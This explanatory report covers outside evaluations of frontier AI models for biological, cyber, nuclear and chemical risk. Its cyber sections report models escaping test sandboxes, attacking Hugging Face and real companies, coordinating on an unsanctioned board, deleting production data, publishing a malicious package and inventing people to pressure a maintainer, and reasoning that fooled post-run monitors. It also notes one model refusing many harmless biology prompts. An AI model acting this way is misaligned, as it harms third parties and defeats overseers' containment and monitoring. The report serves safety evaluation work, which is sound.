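SecureBio uses BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand, to test which requests a model refuses. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) explain in *BioTIER* that 249 of the prompts concern narrow topics with catastrophic potential, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse (dual-use), and 144 concern harmless biology, including some harmless questions about risky subjects. They recommend that public models answer only the harmless prompts, and that verified researchers also get answers to the dual-use ones.

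The evaluators put every prompt to 52 models ten times. If a system filter did not block the request, three smaller language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A useful reply counted as an answer even if it included warnings or a statement of refusal.

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But Sonnet answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio tested after the model's limited release, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones.

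An overall refusal rate can be hard to interpret. A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would have a refusal rate of 63% (249 out of 398). So would a model that answered 37% of the prompts in each group, which would be far more worrying. Results by topic are more informative. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one of the catastrophic themes, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety.

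In early April, SecureBio could not use BioTIER to assess the safeguards that public users of GPT-5.5 would encounter, because OpenAI had turned the filters off. Marshall and colleagues later tested the released model, which refused 67.2% of the prompts in May but only 52.3% on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Over a similar period, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, as Google's system-level filters began to block requests they had previously let through.

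Developers can evidently change safeguards substantially after launch, so a pre-release result soon goes out of date. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and 57% in early November.

BioTIER does not measure whether an answer is accurate or would work, and it uses single questions without follow-ups. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists jailbreaks and prompts in other languages among planned additions. The results may therefore overstate how well a model would resist a determined user. Such a user could also switch models, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse.

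### Methodology review, expert probing and other contractors

OpenAI chose to have outside experts review its methodology for testing gpt-oss. Its researchers had imitated an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Wallace and colleagues particularly thank the researcher Daniel Kang and the evaluators METR and SecureBio for their feedback. OpenAI says the reviewers prompted changes to the training and identified gaps that mattered to the release decision, and that it addressed those gaps.

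OpenAI also used SecureBio's four question tests. On average, the maliciously trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival model with public weights. This comparison was central to the decision because OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little to what anyone could already download. But two other rivals, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had not given any of the rivals the same malicious training. The rivals' worst-case abilities may therefore have been higher than the results suggest, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller.

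Expert probing resembles SecureBio's long conversations, but OpenAI designs the exercise and reports the results. The specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 recorded their ratings in a structured survey. Because they chose their own scenarios, they could follow a plan from beginning to end, which a set of separate questions does not allow.

Some contractors mainly build tests for developers to run. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked with OpenAI on questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Some of the questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves or know the right people in the field. For Anthropic, SecureBio worked with the consultancy Deloitte and the research contractor Signature Science on long virology tasks for agents, according to the *SecureBio* entry in an online guide to the Claude Mythos Preview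 system card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone.

### When the model beats every expert

A score above every expert's is still somewhat useful. It means the developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because the model has less knowledge than a specialist. If a later model scored much lower, the developer would need to find out whether that model had lost the knowledge or was withholding it.

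The score is much less useful for measuring how the danger is growing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about two points more than GPT-5.5 on the virology test, but no human result could show whether those points mattered. The score also doesn't show what a beginner could do in a laboratory with the model's advice. The biodefence researcher Stephen Turner examines the gap between test results and estimates of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

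A model can also score above experts on one test and below them on another. GPT-5.5 remained below the expert baseline of 54% on OpenAI's test of errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI now calls that figure a consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues described it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On Gryphon's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing time per answer, reached 81.67%. These baselines are higher than an average expert's score.

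Grading also becomes a problem. If a model disagrees with the answer key, the evaluator would normally ask an expert to decide, but the model may know more than the expert. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, so that their answers can be graded against the actual results. Donoughe adds that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree with one another.

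Evaluators have begun to use experimental results to judge models' work. In the GPT-5.5 sessions, one checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, not yet published follow-up study. Biologists had also run an AI-written procedure for ABC-Bench on a laboratory robot and confirmed by sequencing that it assembled the DNA correctly. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

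Twenty-one results are too few for a precise score. If a model predicted 15 correctly, or 71%, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be little better than chance. A larger set would narrow the range, but academics would have to keep more of their findings private until the test was over. Donoughe also warns that evaluators cannot use experiments to grade a new theory or research direction this way, because its value usually becomes clear only much later.

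## Cyber risk: security firms, simulated networks and accidents during testing

Cyber tests avoid most of the grading problems of biology tests, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. Most are capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for training and competitions. The evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on a machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was already testing models this way in May 2024. As AISI (2024) explained, the flag is the same each time, so a program can mark an answer by comparing it with the flag. An evaluator can therefore run one challenge hundreds of times without paying an expert to grade the answers, and the marking is accurate even if the model has more expertise than the examiners.

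### Who builds the challenges

University groups supply many of the public challenges. AISI's 2024 tests drew on picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University contest for school students, and on CSAW, a harder contest from New York University. The best models at the time solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges. Experts also wrote AISI ten private challenges, whose solutions no model could have learned from the internet during training.

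Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from Stanford University, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also tested Claude Mythos 5 with ExploitBench and the University of California, Berkeley's CyberGym, which measure whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities.

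Developers also hire security firms. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, builds simulated environments for Anthropic and helps run tests in them. In one scenario, the model plays an employee of a fictional company and attacks that company's internal systems. Anthropic says outside partners provide more varied scenarios than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment.

Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to move from one machine to the next. A range takes more expertise to design than a single challenge, because each machine needs a plausible weakness and the weaknesses have to connect. AISI runs its own ranges. It draws its knowledge of real threats from partners that include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

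### Results on AISI's ranges in 2026

Computer Weekly reports that AISI's hardest individual challenges are at expert level, meaning a person would need up to ten years' work experience to complete them. As of April 2025, no model could complete any of them, according to Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*.

A year later, AISI was testing models on a simulated corporate network, where an attack took 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway. In May, AISI reportedly raised the success rate to 6 in 10. Claude Mythos also became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Tech Jacks Solutions'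 *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. The 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so a rise from 3 to 6 isn't enough to show that performance improved. The difference may not matter much to someone judging the danger, because an attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

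### What a security professional has to judge

Whether anyone would notice a model's attack depends on who is defending the network. On a simulated network without defenders, setting off alarms does not hinder the model, so a security professional has to estimate at which step a real company's staff would have removed it from the network.

The professional also needs to know how much help the model had. In 2024, AISI gave models a command line and file-editing tools, and for harder challenges it added the specialist software that human competitors use. That seems fair, since a real attacker would have the same software. But a tester who gives the model a hint when it gets stuck, or lists the machines to attack in the prompt, is doing part of the attacker's work.

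It is harder to judge what a success would mean for a real network, because the designers of a range put weaknesses into it and make sure that a route to the flag exists. A real network may have no such route, or a much easier one. Accidents during testing in 2026 provided some evidence, when Claude models got into the systems of real organisations through basic problems such as weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it reported this hadn't noticed. However, one of the models had scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, so its success is evidence about the weakest systems on the internet rather than typical ones.

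### OpenAI's escape and Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking the CyberGym test. Fortune (2026) reported that they got internet access by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The evaluator METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to get past the test. OpenAI ran the test environment internally, so it was responsible for containment.

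Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, all involving environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

| Model | Runs | What the model did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
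| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, reached a database of production data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and entered a security company's systems after 15 real systems had installed the package | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
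| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the review. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, so at least some of these tests had internet access about six months before anyone noticed.

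Checking the outgoing connections before each evaluation would probably have exposed the error. Live monitoring could have helped too, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic says both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were out of bounds.

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It had started a company-wide security effort in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

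Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts did not find them. Staff found the set while collecting material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity.

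Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend), because the models had regularly written that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

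### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the filters that developers use against cyber misuse.

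The evaluation compared a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of 122 runs by seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the model.

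AISI was responsible for containment in this case. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had an earlier warning in April, when it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, had identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

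A faulty prompt worsened the behaviour in some runs by leading the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the model had all the instructions it needed.

The accident may also have made some of the measurements unreliable. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. Evaluators who calculate a success rate from repeated runs normally assume that each run starts afresh. If later runs benefit from earlier ones, the rate may overstate what the model can do alone, and ten runs provide less evidence than ten independent attempts.

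### Testing whether clearer instructions would have helped

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code. They simulated the responses to its actions, with no internet connection. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

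Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction in the original prompt might have worked better, since that is where evaluators normally put limits on a test.

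Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they wrote that attacking would harm real people. In a simulated challenge that Anthropic based on its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

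Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this sort of behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules for partners. By default, the test environment must have no connection except to the model, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. The partner should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge has a solution. Anthropic also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a statement that the model has no access, because that statement may turn out to be false. A live monitor must end any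 run that goes out of scope and alert a person.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after NCSC helped strengthen its security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and changes to evaluation design. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI's plans, set out in a technical report, include monitoring its models' reasoning and centralising its incident response.

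In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, published guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to use credentials that expire quickly and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, which is consistent with what Järviniemi and colleagues found.

Tighter containment can cause a developer to miss a dangerous ability, because a model that can't download tools may score lower than it would in the hands of a real attacker. Anthropic therefore still allows internet access in some evaluations, after working out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Simulations also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it was too aware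 of being in a simulation.

### Attacking a network and containing an agent

Irregular and AISI could both build a demanding attack exercise, but keeping an AI agent inside one is a different job, closer to running a secure network. Someone has to block outgoing traffic, confirm that the block works and monitor the agent. Designers of capture-the-flag challenges could often rely on human contestants' good sense to stay within the exercise. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register an account on PyPI, and to get one it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for that number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

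Not all the accidents can be blamed on a lack of containment expertise. AISI had its own sandboxing guidelines and already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. Irregular's error was basic enough that staff at either company could probably have found it if asked to look. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's accident more of a containment story than an attacker story and argued that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. His argument fits the Irregular case well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI had isolated its environment and the models found a flaw that nobody knew about.

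A developer that hires a cyber contractor for its knowledge of attacks needs to check separately that the contractor can contain its tests. The contract could name who tests the isolation before each run and, since some runs last more than a day, who can stop a run overnight.

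## Nuclear and chemical weapons: knowledge held by governments and a few specialists

The people who understand nuclear weapon design learned it inside government programmes and may share it only with people the government has cleared. An American developer therefore has to rely on the government's experts to assess its model, and it learns only what they can share. It cannot hire someone else if it is unhappy with their work, as it could with a cyber contractor. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, since much of the underlying chemistry is in textbooks. Several developers nevertheless test less for chemical risk than for biological risk.

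### Why a retired weapons designer can't write the test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

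If a developer hires a retired weapons designer to write test questions with an answer key, the designer cannot show the developer's engineers any answer that is Restricted Data. The U.S. Code makes it an offence for former government employees and contractors to knowingly pass such data to anyone not authorised to receive it.

An AI developer cannot clear its own engineers to see classified nuclear data. Under the security provisions of the U.S. Code, the government must investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty, and then decide that giving them access would not endanger national security. Contractors and licensees must agree in writing not to give access to anyone who has not been cleared.

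A test of a model's nuclear knowledge that used only unclassified material would mostly show whether the model had learned university physics. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* presumes that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified, but that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data.

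Even the choice of questions could reveal sensitive information. If someone who knows how weapons work picks 50 harmless facts out of thousands, the list shows which facts matter, and the regulations allow for classifying such a compilation. Grading also reveals information, because when a cleared reviewer marks a model's answer as correct, the engineers learn that a particular statement about weapons is true.

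### Secrets a model could work out from public sources

According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson, Restricted Data is classified from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person is a student working from library books. Most other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

Zhang and Henderson's main example is a 1979 court case. The writer Howard Morland had pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. Language models also combine scattered public information, so Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat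 some model output as Restricted Data. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the public can extract such information from them, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data.

The precedent is limited because the judge issued only a preliminary injunction, which doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. The regulations are also open to interpretation. They presume that new information within the definition is classified until an official rules on it, and they apply to anyone who generates it. Yet only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated, and the department must then notify the public. The department seems to have classified such information rarely. Secrecy News reported at least two cases, both involving uranium enrichment methods.

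Under the U.S. Code, someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States faces up to ten years in prison, and someone who intends that injury faces up to life. Zhang and Henderson point out that a developer's own published warnings about nuclear risk could help the government show that the developer had reason to believe a disclosure would be used this way. The threat of prosecution gives developers a good reason to involve the government early, but it may also discourage them from examining nuclear risks closely on their own.

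### How the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, NNSA also leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that November. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed this was the first time anyone had run a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. In that environment, cleared specialists could ask the questions they cared about and keep both questions and answers on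 a classified system.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, and probably knows only part of them. Its 2025 system cards say that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. An engineer who learns that a model is "concerning" in some area, but can't see the conversations, has little information for fixing the problem.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators to help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email.

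NNSA could not share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from example prompts NNSA provided, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

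A list that Anthropic's staff may read must omit some of what NNSA knows, so the classifier could miss a conversation that only a cleared specialist would recognise as dangerous. NNSA's checks would catch that kind of error only if the test prompts included such conversations, but the prompts had to meet the same restrictions as the list.

### What a test on 300 prompts can show

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says there were more than 300 prompts.

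These figures imply how many of the prompts were harmless. Let *h* be the share of harmful prompts. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the rest, so

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962,

which gives an *h* of about 0.73. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. An early version of Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* got this error the wrong way round. Its correction explains that the remaining 5.2% were harmful conversations labelled as harmless.

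The detection rate is reasonably solid for prompts of this kind, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain because it was measured on only about 80 prompts. None of them triggered a false alarm, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result (0.963 to the power of 80) even if the true rate were 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3.7%.

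Both calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of real conversations, but Anthropic generated them from a limited set of examples. The prompts were probably more alike, and more clearly harmful or harmless, than what users type. Axios also reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final score came from prompts that had already been used to adjust the classifier, it is probably too high.

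The classifier's headline accuracy of 96% is a poor guide to how it would perform in use, because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. A program that labelled every prompt dangerous would have scored 73% on this test. On real traffic, where almost every prompt is harmless, a program that labelled none dangerous would be more than 99.9% accurate.

### When dangerous conversations are very rare

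If Anthropic screened a million conversations and ten were dangerous (an invented figure), the classifier would flag nine or ten of them at the reported detection rate. The usefulness of its flags would then depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous | Harmless test prompts needed, with no false alarms, to rule out a higher rate |
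|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 | 30,000 |

A team can read 100 conversations, but it would struggle with 37,000. Automatically blocking that many would mainly inconvenience students, journalists and reactor engineers.

The real false-alarm rate is probably well below 3.7%, since most conversations with Claude are unrelated to nuclear physics and easy to classify. But when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classed them as harmless. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the middle row of the table would improve from 1 in 106 to about 1 in 2. But the second check can also make mistakes,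 and an innocent-sounding cover story that gets past the classifier may well get past it too.

How much traffic a classifier monitors matters as much as its accuracy. In August 2025, the classifier was experimental and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that percentage were 10%, even a perfect classifier would catch only about one dangerous conversation in ten.

Anthropic also reports an unplanned test in which the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red teamers, who didn't know about the classifier. This is some evidence that the classifier works outside the original test set. However, obviously dangerous prompts are easier to catch than those of an engineer who splits a project into routine questions.

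### Objections to the nuclear work

Outsiders can't check the partnership's results because they can't see the indicators or the red-teaming findings. They have to trust two organisations that both have reasons to call the project a success. The Department of Energy has since joined Anthropic in a wider programme. Anthropic agreed to offer the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers for work on energy, biology and scientific productivity, and cited the classifier as one of their past projects together.

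Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because a weapons programme could use a published list of indicators to work out which questions to rephrase. NNSA also knows far more about the subject than any independent reviewer could and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell Claude. But Anthropic could publish the false-alarm rate from a year of real use, or the share of traffic it monitors, without helping anyone build a weapon. A reviewer from another agency with security clearance could also examine the full results and publish a verdict without the details.

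Only a few developers have such a relationship with the government. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Zhang and Henderson argue that informal contacts may work for a handful of large laboratories but that smaller developers need a clear process. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill that would direct NNSA to set up an AI nuclear evaluation programme, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). In June, NNSA (2026) launched a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. NNSA described it as part of its digital modernisation, but it could presumably also make it easier to test models on classified questions.

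A more fundamental objection is that a chatbot's knowledge of weapon design may not matter much. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources to show that governments needed to guard plutonium better. Experts who took part in workshops for the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) similarly saw access to high-quality nuclear material as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. The Forum concludes that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing models.

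This argument is strong for terrorists, who would have to steal the material, but weaker for a state that can make its own and might save time with better technical advice. A model could also help with the theft. The workshop participants worried that AI could piece together scattered public information about a facility's layout and supply chain, plan an attack, or deceive staff with convincing messages. Some of these abilities overlap with those that cyber evaluators already test.

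The Forum held the workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It limited them to theft and sabotage at civilian sites because weapon design would have required classified information, so the participants could not measure how much a model might help with design. Even for civilian sites, the Forum found that secrecy about threats and vulnerabilities makes it hard for companies to design tests or set thresholds. The Forum's members are developers, which would benefit if regulators focused on the sites.

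### Who tests for chemical risk

Developers often group chemistry with biology in their safety frameworks but test it less. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability together, but the tests it reported for gpt-oss and GPT-5.5 are largely about biology. Anthropic said in its 2025 system cards that it ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology, and that it relied on analysis by government institutes in the United States and Britain. Google said in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 that it had no open-ended chemistry assessment of its own, although its outside testers covered the subject.

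The government's role in chemical testing is less clear than in nuclear testing. The Department of Energy says it leads assessments of nuclear threats but coordinates those of chemical threats across the US government. The Commerce Department's AI centre has also agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026).

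Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has run dedicated chemical tests. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, all now old, from seven developers. The laboratory's biology tests covered hazardous knowledge and the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, but its chemistry tests covered only hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and whether the models refused harmful requests. It could not rule out that most of the models were in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

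### Amazon's study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights measured uplift in all four CBRN fields. Non-experts wrote plans for simulated attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the language model.

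The definition of a non-expert varied by field. Participants in the chemical part had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. The radiological part also required one relevant course, while the nuclear part had no minimum.

One group planned with the model from the start, and another used only a search engine and other public tools. A third began without the model and revised its plans with it on a second day. A technical panel scored the accuracy and completeness of each step on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. A separate panel graded the operational side of each plan, estimating, for example, how likely the security forces were to intervene.

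Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's. But they confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological field. Both findings can be true because participants without the model could have found equally good instructions with a search engine.

The chemical result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that the model helped. With 30 people in each group and scores that typically vary by two points around the average (both invented figures), a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. It would be more likely to miss a smaller one. A written plan also doesn't show whether its author could have carried it out.

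The second-day comparison includes no group that revised its plans without the model, so an improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time. That would tend to make the model look more helpful than it was.

The nuclear scenario shows how much a result can depend on the choice of steps. Participants had to obtain material, transport it and cross an international border, but the scenario included no production or weapon-building stage. The test therefore could not have measured help with weapon design, where NNSA's specialists have knowledge that a company can't get elsewhere.

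The specialists from Nemesys Insights co-authored the study and helped Amazon define its criteria, so the study was not an independent check. Gupta and colleagues present it mainly as a way to measure uplift, and say the findings describe a model under controlled conditions before release. They also note that no model report assessed against the STREAM reporting framework met all of its criteria for chemical and biological evaluations.

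### What multiple-choice chemistry scores leave out

Few published expert baselines exist for chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2024 that several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. That baseline combines the two subjects and measures academic knowledge. Nothing comparable to the Virology Capabilities Test seems to exist for chemical weapons.

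One widely used public set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, contains 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% of four-option questions right. If it can rule out two wrong options each time, it will get about 50%, even if it can't answer any of the questions without a list of options, which a user seeking help would not have.

The content of the questions is a bigger limitation than their format. Amazon's chemical scenario covered acquiring materials, production, weaponisation, deployment, personal protection and getting round defences, but questions about reactions and properties mainly concern production. They don't show whether a model can predict that a supplier will report an order, or that a process that works in a flask will fail in a larger vessel. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo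 underground in 1995, had its own production plant and trained chemists who would presumably have done well on a multiple-choice test, yet it killed far fewer people than it could have.

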